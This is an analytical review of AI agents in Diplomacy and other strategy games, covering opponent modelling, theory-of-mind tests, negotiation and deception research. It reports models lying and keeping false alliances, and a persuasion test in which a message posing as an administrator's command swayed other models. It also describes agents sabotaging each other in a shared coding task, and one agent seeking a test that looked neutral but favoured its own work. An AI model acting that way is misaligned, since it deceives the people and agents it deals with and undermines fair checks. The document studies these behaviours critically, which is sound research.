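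Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, got strong moves from a language model by training it further on Diplomacy positions. A player with many units has an astronomical number of possible combinations of orders, so DipLLM picks an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen:

P(all orders) = P(order 1) × P(order 2 | order 1) × P(order 3 | orders 1 and 2) × …

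The model needed both this method and the extra training. Against six copies of DipNet, an older program that learned from human games, it won no games when it chose all its orders at once, with or without the training. Choosing one order at a time raised its win rate to 6.7%, and adding the training raised it to 25.2%.

In games without messages against a mixed group of programs, DipLLM won 22.3% of the time and Cicero 20.5%. Neither used its slower planning search in those games. When Xu and colleagues restored Cicero's search, DipLLM still won more than an equal share of its games against six copies of Cicero.

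DipLLM's developers say it needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data. They estimated this from the number of processors each project used, because Meta's team didn't publish an exact amount. An earlier system, DipNet, generated the games DipLLM learned from, and a search method closely related to Cicero's estimated the value of the moves. Still, a fairly modest amount of extra training took a language model from hopeless to better than Cicero at choosing moves.

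Xu and colleagues also describe a game in which DipLLM, as England, held France's attention with armies in Burgundy and Picardy while its fleets attacked the poorly defended mid-Atlantic. They call this deception. It worked as a feint, but the army moves may have been worth making even if they hadn't distracted France, and we can't tell from the moves alone whether DipLLM expected France to misread them.

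DipLLM played only against other programs, and its moves might work less well with human allies. But a better planner might also have helped Cicero win more games against people without any improvement in its messages.

### General-purpose models

Cicero and DipLLM were both trained specifically for Diplomacy. In June 2025 the online publication Every launched a version of the game for general-purpose language models. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models. Seven play at a time, and each can send up to five messages before every set of moves. Every reports that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players."

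Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* describes a game in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing as Germany, looked likely to win. OpenAI's o3 organised a coalition to stop Germany, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won. According to a longer copy of the newsletter on ElevenReader, o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns. Anthropic's Claude models tended to keep cooperating even when it meant certain defeat.

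These stories suggest that o3 was capable of more patience than Cicero, because it had to maintain a false impression over many turns. They don't show that o3 won by lying, since a player that is better at moving its armies is also better placed to profit from a betrayal.

Alex Duffy, who built Every's game, and his colleagues later turned the idea into a more controlled test. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The scaffold described the board in text and listed every legal move. Each set of moves followed three rounds of negotiation, and games ended by 1925. Duffy and colleagues scored them with this formula:

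score = years survived + supply centres + years left before 1925 in the event of a win

If years count from 1900, a France that survives to the end with 10 centres scores 35. o3 came top with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Larger models generally did better, as these results for models of known size show:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
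| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 29.4 |

Model size is only loosely related to performance in Diplomacy. Llama 3.3 beat a Qwen model more than three times its size, and the leading models' margins of error overlap. A bigger model may also do better for reasons other than strategic skill, such as making fewer mistakes with the rules. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders.

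Results also depended heavily on the instructions. Mistral Small originally used 58.9% of its orders to keep units in place, which usually wastes a turn. After Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to demand attacks and gave more examples of how units can support each other, the figure fell to 24.1%. With the new prompt, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. The model hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the scaffold, and most of the new prompt's guidance was tactical.

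The researchers also compared o3 and Kimi K2 with and without messages. o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages and by 0.65 points with them, though the smaller lead could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. The samples are too small to establish that messaging made o3 play worse. But o3's lead over Kimi K2 evidently didn't depend on persuasion or lies, which is a reason to be careful with the stories from Every's games.

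Breaking promises doesn't seem to separate good players from bad ones. In a further analysis of four models, Kimi K2 broke 51.2% of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2%, but their scores were close. Duffy and colleagues call these broken promises betrayals, but some were probably accidental, because a model can promise to support another player's unit and then write an invalid order. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises of support, and the same researchers found that models often got support orders wrong.

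### Persuasion in a single turn

Whole games are expensive to run and their results vary widely, so Duffy and colleagues developed Critical State Analysis, in which they save one important moment from a game and replay it between 30 and 120 times under different conditions. The replays use about an eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need. Every persuader also faces the same position, so a better result can't be due to a stronger army.

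The researchers used this approach to test persuasion. In the saved position, all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve their attitudes, using one assigned method: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a message posing as a command from the system's administrator. Mistral Small played all the other powers. The researchers ran 20 trials for each method and counted a success whenever a power stopped describing Turkey as an enemy, however small the change.

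The researchers report success rates of 31% for the fake command and 11% for lies. These figures measure attitudes after a single conversation, and don't show whether anyone stopped attacking Turkey or whether Turkey went on to win. The size of the gap is also doubtful, because elsewhere the researchers say the fake command succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method, but produced shifts in attitude more than twice as large.

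Lies and apologies worked noticeably better than reason, empathy or fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1 were the best persuaders, and GPT-4.1 mini achieved little without the fake command. This is some evidence that models differ in their ability to influence others, apart from the tactics they use. However, the fake command exploits models' tendency to follow instructions, and would presumably fail with a human player. Mistral Small, the only target Duffy and colleagues tested, may also be unusually easy to fool.

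### Which messages go with winning?

If talk matters in Diplomacy, successful players should send some kinds of message more often than other players do. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, looked for such patterns in about 4,000 games between people. They divided messages into eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. They compared several language models' labels with their own on a sample of 128 messages, then used a language model to label the messages in the games.

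All eight tactics correlated positively with gaining supply centres. The correlation with a player's gains that year was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20), and weakest for personal thoughts (0.13). These effects are small, and even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. A program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would do well was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

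Doing well in a game could lead players to write friendlier, more detailed messages, rather than the messages helping them win. Players have more moves to discuss when they are about to capture a centre, and more to apologise for when they have just taken one from an ally. Committed players may also both write more and plan better.

Li and colleagues then asked three fairly small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to write the next message in 1,000 human negotiations. Magistral, the largest, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 differed most, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three fell short in reassurance and personal thoughts. Further training on messages from people who had gained centres brought the models closer to human style, although those two tactics remained difficult.

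The researchers didn't test whether the retrained models won more games. Sounding like a successful negotiator may not help an agent much if it makes poor moves, and Cicero did very well even though it sounded different enough for people to identify it.

### Modelling other players and influencing them

Diplomacy provides stronger evidence that AI systems succeed by modelling other players than that they succeed by influencing them. Cicero clearly did model others. Its forecasts took account of what each player had heard and wanted, and it changed its moves when the forecasts changed. But Meta's team built that ability into the planner by hand and supplied it with a huge record of human play, so Cicero's success is little evidence that a general-purpose model would have the same ability.

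The evidence for general-purpose models is more indirect. Duffy and colleagues found that Kimi K2 wrote aggressive messages to weak opponents and much more restrained ones to strong opponents. They see this as a sign of opponent modelling, but Kimi K2 might also have been reacting to its own position on the board, since a losing player has less reason to be aggressive.

The evidence that influence wins games is even weaker. Cicero persuaded people only half as often as other people did, and o3 outscored Kimi K2 in games without messages. A better test would have the same agent play many games against people who didn't know which player it was, and let it send messages in a randomly chosen half of those games.

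Training might also make influence more important. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the hypotheses that, as training progresses, agents increasingly rally allies against a shared enemy and offer specific concessions in return for specific commitments. If agents learned to do this because it helped them win, that would be better evidence than their ability to write such messages.

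The general-purpose models in these Diplomacy experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may be much better at influencing others. Patel's Blood on the Clocktower games are tentative evidence of this, because GPT-6 Astra had a big advantage over Claude Opus 4.6 in a game with no armies to manoeuvre.

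## Reasoning about other agents: what counts and what has been measured

Reasoning about other agents means estimating what they believe, want and will do, then choosing an action that suits the estimate. Diplomacy mixes both steps with army tactics, so it's hard to tell why an agent lost. Researchers have therefore built simpler tests that examine each step more directly.

### Recognising a belief and acting on it

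Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others and to work out how these affect their behaviour. The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone with theory of mind expects Sally to look in the basket, because she doesn't know that the marble has moved.

Opponent modelling means forming an estimate of another party and using it to choose an action. It can be much cruder than theory of mind. A poker program that counts how often a player folds is modelling an opponent, even if it represents nothing about what the player believes. Opponent-modelling systems usually have one part that estimates what the opponent is doing and another that decides how to respond (Caen et al., 2026, *StratFormer*), so a good estimate doesn't help if the second part ignores it.

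Language models can fail in this way. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compared questions about what a character knows with questions about what the character will do. For example, if a shopper picks up a carton of milk that has gone sour, with no sign of it on the outside, one question might ask whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, and another whether the shopper will buy it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The model was making a systematic mistake, presumably by predicting what someone who knew the milk was sour would do.

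When the researchers reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its score on behaviour rose to 63.2%. Much of its original failure therefore came from not using information it could already supply. Showing the model similar questions with their answers raised its behaviour score to 66.0%, but its score on judging the character's action fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

Larger models have a smaller gap, at least in simple settings. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a list of beliefs to create in others and let the models move people and objects between rooms. For example, a model could make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by letting her see it there, sending her out and then moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human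 participants, although its results depended more on the story's setting, such as a hospital or a hotel.

The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times higher when it only had to answer questions. GPT-5 did about equally well either way.

Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive signal for alignment. But creating a false belief also requires hiding events from the character, so the models may have scored lower because the task is harder, rather than because they tend to avoid deception. The human participants were also better at creating true beliefs.

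The gap can also reappear as a game gets more complicated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares GPT-5.4 mini's choices in repeated games with the best replies to its own stated beliefs about its opponent. The best reply would have earned more than the model's own play in 8.5% of trials when each player had two possible actions, and in 28.1% when each had three, which is still far fewer than a turn in Diplomacy offers.

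### How far ahead to think

Predicting another player is harder when that player is also trying to predict you. Economists study this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If people picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who expects this should pick 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33.3 should pick 22.2, and so on. After k steps of this reasoning, the guess is

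50 × (2/3)ᵏ

Three steps give 14.8, and each further step brings the guess closer to zero. If everyone picks zero, nobody can do better by changing their number, so zero is the game's equilibrium.

But zero is usually a bad guess against people. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports an average guess of 36.6 in a new sample, almost the same as the 36.7 in the first round of a well-known 1995 experiment. Two-thirds of 36.7 is about 24.5, so a player who stops after two steps of reasoning will do better than one who continues to zero. Playing well therefore requires judging how many steps the others will take.

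A player may also expect a mixture of opponents, as in the "cognitive hierarchy" model that *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes. If half the opponents pick 50 on average and the other half pick 33.3, the overall average is 41.7 and the best guess is two-thirds of that, or 27.8.

The game tests reasoning about others only when there are at least three players. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) points out that with two players, the lower number always wins. For example, if one picks 30 and the other 60, the target is 30. Zero is therefore a safe choice whatever the opponent does.

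In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (October 2025), Kim asked 28 models to play against imaginary humans, imaginary AI models, and AI models "like you". Twenty-one guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans. Their typical guess was zero against other AI models and 20 against humans, not far from the 24.5 that would have been ideal in the 1995 experiment.

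Kim calls this self-awareness, but a model could behave this way just by assuming that computers are more logical than people. Telling the models that their opponents were like them lowered their guesses by only about one point on average. The results are better evidence that the models adjusted to the kind of opponent they expected, though even this adjustment might come from training on text about the game, since its usual results appear in many textbooks. Some older models seem to have had one stock answer whoever their opponents were. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50, Claude 3 Haiku 33 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 22.

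### Social reasoning or familiar patterns?

Language models learn from text that includes strategy guides and many published experiments and stories about people with mistaken beliefs. A model might therefore give the right answer because a problem resembles one in its training data, without working out what anyone believes. An agent that relies on such resemblance is likely to fail when a negotiation takes an unusual turn.

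In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested a version of this explanation on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. In one game, four players each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each player, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor with less. People typically give about half at first and then less over ten rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

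The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but they didn't cut their contributions in a round they knew was the last. Teo concludes that they recognised the type of game and retrieved a fixed way of playing it. This may be true of Qwen 2.5, but Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round.

One way to test the explanation is to alter a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate over theory of mind in language models to Michal Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests for children. Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the stories made such models fail. Later, GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on stories found by a program that searched for difficult ones. *A formal definition and meta-model for a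 machine theory of mind* (2026) finds that most researchers have reached sceptical conclusions.

Newer models do much better but still make some of the same mistakes. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and a Claude model made no mistakes on the standard Sally-Anne tests and handled most of the new stories well, but two kinds of change made nearly all the models fail.

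In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is apparently in plain view, so Adu would see it on returning. Claude's answer looks like pattern matching, but De Haan and colleagues blame difficulty picturing the scene, noting that the models had improved on many other kinds of test. They attribute the improvement to finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of social reasoning. With only a few stories of each type, the error could come from either pattern matching or difficulty picturing the scene.

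Researchers can also change the rules. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes disguised versions of simple games such as tic-tac-toe. Models played these about as well as the originals, which the paper presents as evidence of reasoning during play. Entirely new games are a better test, because the models often recognised the disguised games and could have drawn on what they had read about them.

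In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which two copies of a model must pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one copy plays a chef and the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "herbs" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows the other's job, both should pick "spade". If neither knows the other's job, both should pick "time", which has no special connection with either job.

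Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations, but struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models succeeded only about 20–30% of the time when one player had more information than the other. They often acted as if their partner had the same information they did. In a negotiation, a seller who made this mistake might assume a buyer already knew about a cheaper delivery option and never mention it.

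The comparison is somewhat biased toward Gemini 3.1 Pro because the same model wrote the word lists. Nearly all its competitors were fairly small open models, so the results provide little evidence about other leading systems.

### Adapting to an opponent who changes

An agent that models its opponent should change its play when the opponent does. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After the opponent switched strategy, the best language model took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4. However, only ten people took part, and the paper's introduction contradicts this result, stating that people adapted faster.

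Quick adaptation in this game is weak evidence of opponent modelling. A player using tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, responds to a change after one round. Models could have learned a general rule like this that works reasonably well against many opponents, even though, as *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) correctly argues, they can't have memorised how to beat unfamiliar opponents that act partly at random.

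In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) found that models used human rules of thumb in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, but applied them more rigidly than people and responded less to changes in the game. Some methods for improving negotiating agents have a similar weakness. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) has a model play the part of its opponent, using the record of earlier rounds, but treats the opponent's behaviour as constant. If a buyer accepts ten high prices and then refuses five, a simple average still predicts a 67% chance of acceptance next time.

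People don't always adapt either. In *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. Humans beat the language models, which used simpler and more stereotyped strategies, but the humans hardly changed their own strategies when the models joined. By contrast, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites an experiment with the two-thirds game in which people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people.

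### Longer games and bargaining

Success in a longer game also depends on planning, so a bad result doesn't necessarily show bad social reasoning. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both with planning puzzles, board games, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and must infer what their partners' hints mean. OpenAI's o1 averaged 16.4 points out of 25 with two players and 14.2 with five. It solved only about 59% of the planning puzzles, which involved no other players. Yao and colleagues concluded that most models of the time lacked social intelligence, but weak planning could explain some of the models' failures.

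Imran's study of the bluffing card game Coup shows how a player can read an opponent using little more than arithmetic. Players claim to hold cards that allow certain actions, and others can challenge a claim they don't believe. Across 53 games between models from mid-2025, GPT-5 was particularly good at choosing when to challenge. In one game, a player claimed to have a Duke. GPT-5 calculated that the player's last card was one of three Dukes or one Contessa, a 75% chance of a Duke, and did not challenge.

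This calculation counts cards and ignores how the player behaves. Suppose the player would always claim a Duke when holding one, but would bluff only half the time when holding the Contessa. The chance that the claim is true then becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 86%

Opponent modelling is used to estimate how often an opponent bluffs. GPT-5's success with challenges could therefore come from careful counting, good opponent modelling, or both. Imran acknowledges that the models' training data probably also included material about Coup, and that luck decided many games.

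The conquest game that O'Neill and colleagues built in 2026 is less familiar, although its rules are based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. They see only the territories they hold or border. In 82 games that each had one human against three AI agents, the humans won 41.5%. From the same starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% and a mix of six models won 22.0%.

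Negotiation clearly mattered in a larger set of games, where agents won 22.2% of the time normally and 12.3% when they couldn't negotiate. The gap may not reflect negotiating skill alone, because rivals who could still talk to each other might have joined forces against the silent player. In Diplomacy, by contrast, copies of Cicero did about as well without useful messages.

Of the new instructions, telling agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate the most, to about 33%. But telling them instead to bargain harder, or to seek more military support, still raised it to 30.9%, so most of the improvement did not require telling them to lie.

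Extra reasoning can also help. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, October 2025) tested models with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Two copies of each model divided items that they valued differently, agreed on what to keep in a sinking balloon, and rearranged objects on separate grids to make the grids match. With reasoning, GPT-5's average score rose from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100, at nearly four times the cost. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 35.7, while a version of it trained to reason scored 15.1 and often repeated itself.

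Hakimov and colleagues see the gains as evidence of real strategic adaptation. But their scores also depended on following the rules, and two of the games required a lot of arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Part of their analysis of adaptation examined the models' reasoning on the first turn, when the other player had done little that they could adapt to. The games also mostly rewarded good joint results, so the scores measure the ability to create value more than the ability to claim it from a determined opponent.

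### Whom to trust and when to compromise

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes three experiments on problems that negotiators often face: unreliable information, scattered information and conflicting instructions.

In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could identify the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lying rate increased, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62.

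This is a useful test of opponent modelling, because the agent had to learn about a particular source and act on what it learned. It's less demanding as a test of theory of mind, because an agent could succeed by counting contradictions without considering why a scout might lie. The scouts also followed scripts, so they couldn't change tactics when the agent stopped believing them.

The second experiment gave four agents different facts about a choice between two options. For example, all four might know the same three strengths of one job candidate, while each knows a different strength of a second candidate. Each agent then prefers the first candidate, but together they know four strengths of the second and only three of the first. To choose correctly, each agent has to share what only it knows and take the others' information seriously.

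Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the facts known to every agent favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the groups' errors must have come from failing to share or use information.

In the third experiment, three copies of a model worked on the same piece of software, each told to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement.

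Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by testing which version of the software ran fastest, and the losers gave up their original instructions. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. Finding such a test takes some understanding of what the other agents would accept. Human negotiators use the same tactic when they argue over which "objective" standard should set a price.

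Anthropic argues from these results that prosociality, roughly the tendency to cooperate and consider others, is separate from other capabilities. Its main evidence is that Mythos models often shut out their rivals before making peace, so greater skill let them use force sooner. But Mythos 5 also led the first two experiments and nearly always reached a truce in the third, as we'd expect if social and other abilities tend to improve together. A truce also reflects both an agent's inclinations and its abilities. Agents in Anthropic's separate pricing experiment had little trouble cooperating when it meant keeping prices high.

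The group decisions are better evidence that a model can have one ability without another. Several models were nearly perfect alone and worse than chance together, so a test of individual judgement would have been almost useless for predicting how well they would work as a group.

Anthropic's explanation is that the models understand in the abstract that sources have incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but don't act on this unless prompted. The reminders that helped Llama predict behaviour and the instructions that helped agents in the conquest game are consistent with this. Anthropic could test it by warning the listener that one of the scouts may be lying. If the Sonnet models then caught up with Mythos 5, their problem would be a lack of suspicion, and a company could fix much of it with a better prompt. If they still fell behind, they would probably lack the skill to work out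 whom to believe.

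## Manipulation, deception and bluffing by AI negotiators

Negotiators try to influence what others believe, and AI systems in negotiation games often do so dishonestly. A false statement can have several causes, and some kinds of deception take very little skill, but reports about these systems tend to present their lies as signs of strategic skill.

### Six ways to use another buyer

Suppose the seller of a used machine wants the buyer to know that someone else is interested. Depending on the facts and the setting, this can be anything from a lie to a good reason to pay more:

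| What the seller does | The facts | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Says another buyer is interested | The seller knows there isn't one | Lying |
| Says someone else has asked about the machine | Someone did, but has since bought a different one | Misleading with a true statement |
| Says nothing more about a rival buyer mentioned last week | The rival was real but has dropped out | Concealment |
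| Says another buyer is interested, in a classroom exercise that allows invented offers | There isn't one, and both sides know the rules | Bluffing within agreed rules |
| Shows the buyer a written offer of 85 | The offer is genuine | Persuasion by reasons |
| Keeps bringing up the rival and demands an answer in five minutes | The rival is real, but the seller could easily wait | Manipulation by pressure |

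A liar says something they believe to be false to make someone else believe it. Deception is broader and means acting to cause a false belief in another party for one's own ends, with or without a false statement. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, count changing the subject to something true as deception without lying.

Concealment is harder to classify. The silent seller in the table doesn't correct the buyer's belief, which came from the seller's own words and is now false. Most people would call this deceptive. But a seller who never mentioned a rival has no general duty to say that there isn't one.

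Whether a false claim is a fair bluff depends on what both sides have accepted. In poker, everyone knows that players may misrepresent their cards, so nobody can fairly complain. Negotiators often expect each other to exaggerate their limits, but a buyer may reasonably take a seller's claim about a rival at face value. A consumer who deals with a seller's AI agent may not have agreed to any rules that allow bluffing.

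Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This account fits the five-minute deadline if the deadline makes the buyer panic. It fits the invented rival less well, because a buyer who raises their offer after hearing about a rival may be reasoning well from a false premise. Robert Noggle has defended another account, on which manipulation is a kind of trickery that tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. That covers the invented rival and an attempt to make the buyer more anxious than the situation warrants. Other philosophers emphasise pressure short of coercion, which covers the seller's repeated demands even if the buyer stays calm and believes nothing false.

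A broad definition of manipulation, as influencing someone's choice by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, can cover all these cases. Deception is then one form of it. The written offer isn't manipulation on any of these accounts, but it may raise the price as much as the lie does, so an agent that gets a better price by talking hasn't necessarily manipulated anyone.

### What a false statement by a model shows

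Strategic deception is a likely explanation for an AI seller's invention of a rival buyer if the seller has access to the truth, the falsehood serves its goal, and its behaviour varies with the listener and the stakes. For example, its records might show no other enquiries, and it might invent rivals only when the buyer can't check and there is a lot of money to gain.

The agent may instead have made an error, such as confusing this machine with another one that did attract a second buyer. It may have been playing a role, since the text it learned from includes many sellers who talk this way. Cicero's excuse that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend probably came from imitating people. Or the agent may have been following a prompt that invites lying, such as an instruction to get the highest price by any means. A false claim can still do harm in all these cases, but it's weaker evidence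 that the model worked out for itself when lying would help.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this with eight recent models. In its game, four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two agents, and nothing to larger groups. An agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone does.

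The researchers classed the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of 392 games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. They then told all the agents that one of them knew which room to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to zero and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, but Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive. The number of games with outright false statements rose from one to 42, and nearly all of these statements were denials of having the information.

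The models changed their behaviour when the listeners knew more, which is fairly good evidence against simple error. They may still have been role-playing or following instructions, since every agent was told to maximise its score and the informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret.

In another variation, the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Opus 5's rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. The warning raised the stakes for the other agents but left the informed agent's reward the same, so a purely selfish strategist would have had no reason to act differently. The result is therefore better evidence about the models' concern for others than about whether their deception was strategic.

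A prompt may still encourage deception after an explicit instruction to deceive is removed. Pham (2025) found in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* that four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, always chose deception over confession in one game even without such an instruction. Offering a choice between confessing and deceiving may itself suggest that deception is a normal move.

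### LieCraft

In LieCraft, Olson and colleagues' game of secret sabotage, five players go on three missions and choose before each one whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without the others identifying them, and cooperators earn points for correct accusations. The researchers set the rewards so that defectors should score higher on average, to compensate for the risk of defecting.

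Olson and colleagues ran over 1,000 games, using the same rules with ten different stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Missions on which it cooperated | Overall skill rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 29.4 |
| o4-mini | 78% | 24.5 |
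| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 21.8 |

The two models that defected most often had the lowest skill ratings of the twelve. Claude was the most successful defector, winning nearly half the games in which it defected. That win rate may overstate its skill at deception, because a model that rarely defects may do so only when its chances are good.

Cooperation rates varied widely with the story. Gemma 3 27B cooperated 100% of the time in the insurance story but only 19% in one about parenting. Claude cooperated 100% of the time in the hospital story. Its lowest rates were 76% in the fantasy quest and 74% in a story that reversed the usual roles by making the cooperators criminals. Since the rules were the same each time, a model's choice to deceive evidently depended on more than the points it could win. Claude's choices also suggest that it treated deception as more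 acceptable in a fantasy or against criminals.

The researchers also tested whether the open models responded to the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten made little difference to most of them. We'd expect this from a player who wants to maximise points, because the change doesn't affect which role is better. Multiplying only the reward for catching a defector changed some models' choices, which suggests that they considered the risk.

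To measure detection, Olson and colleagues gave more credit for finding a lone defector than for finding one of several. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser. Models that were better at accusing also tended to be better at sabotage.

The researchers sorted the models' successful deceptive remarks by type and recorded no false statements for ten of the twelve models. The models mostly steered the discussion or shifted blame.

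### Deception when nobody mentions it

LieCraft still tells players that deception is an option, whereas the prompts in the resource-gathering simulation from *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* never mention it. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) describes that simulation more fully.

Four GPT-5.4 agents shared a settlement that used one unit of food and one of water every round. They explored four regions, and each agent saw only the region it was in. Every round, each agent wrote a private plan, could send messages, and then moved, gathered, deposited supplies or stayed put. In some games, every agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive. In others, it was to finish with the most resources, and a third set of games mixed the two goals. The researchers ran 150 games of ten rounds, which gave 6,000 observations, one per agent per round.

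| | Aligned goals | Competitive goals |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of messages that could be checked | 28.65% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 24.65% |
| Rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 6.15% |
| Share of planned deception with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 92.9% |

The definition of deception may explain much of the aligned agents' higher share of deceptive messages. A program compared each message with what the sender had personally seen, and counted any claim about a region the sender had never visited as a fabrication. If one agent finds water by the river and tells a second, who passes the news on to a third, the second agent's true and helpful message counts as deceptive. Aligned agents sent twice as many messages, so they probably passed on more second-hand news.

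Fabrications also became two to seven times as common between the first round and the last. Shi links this to growing pressure as supplies ran down, but acknowledges that other things changed too. For example, agents in the first round had hardly any reports from others to repeat. Some of the increase may be real invention, but the aligned agents' plans rarely showed any intention to deceive, so error explains their fabrications better than strategy does.

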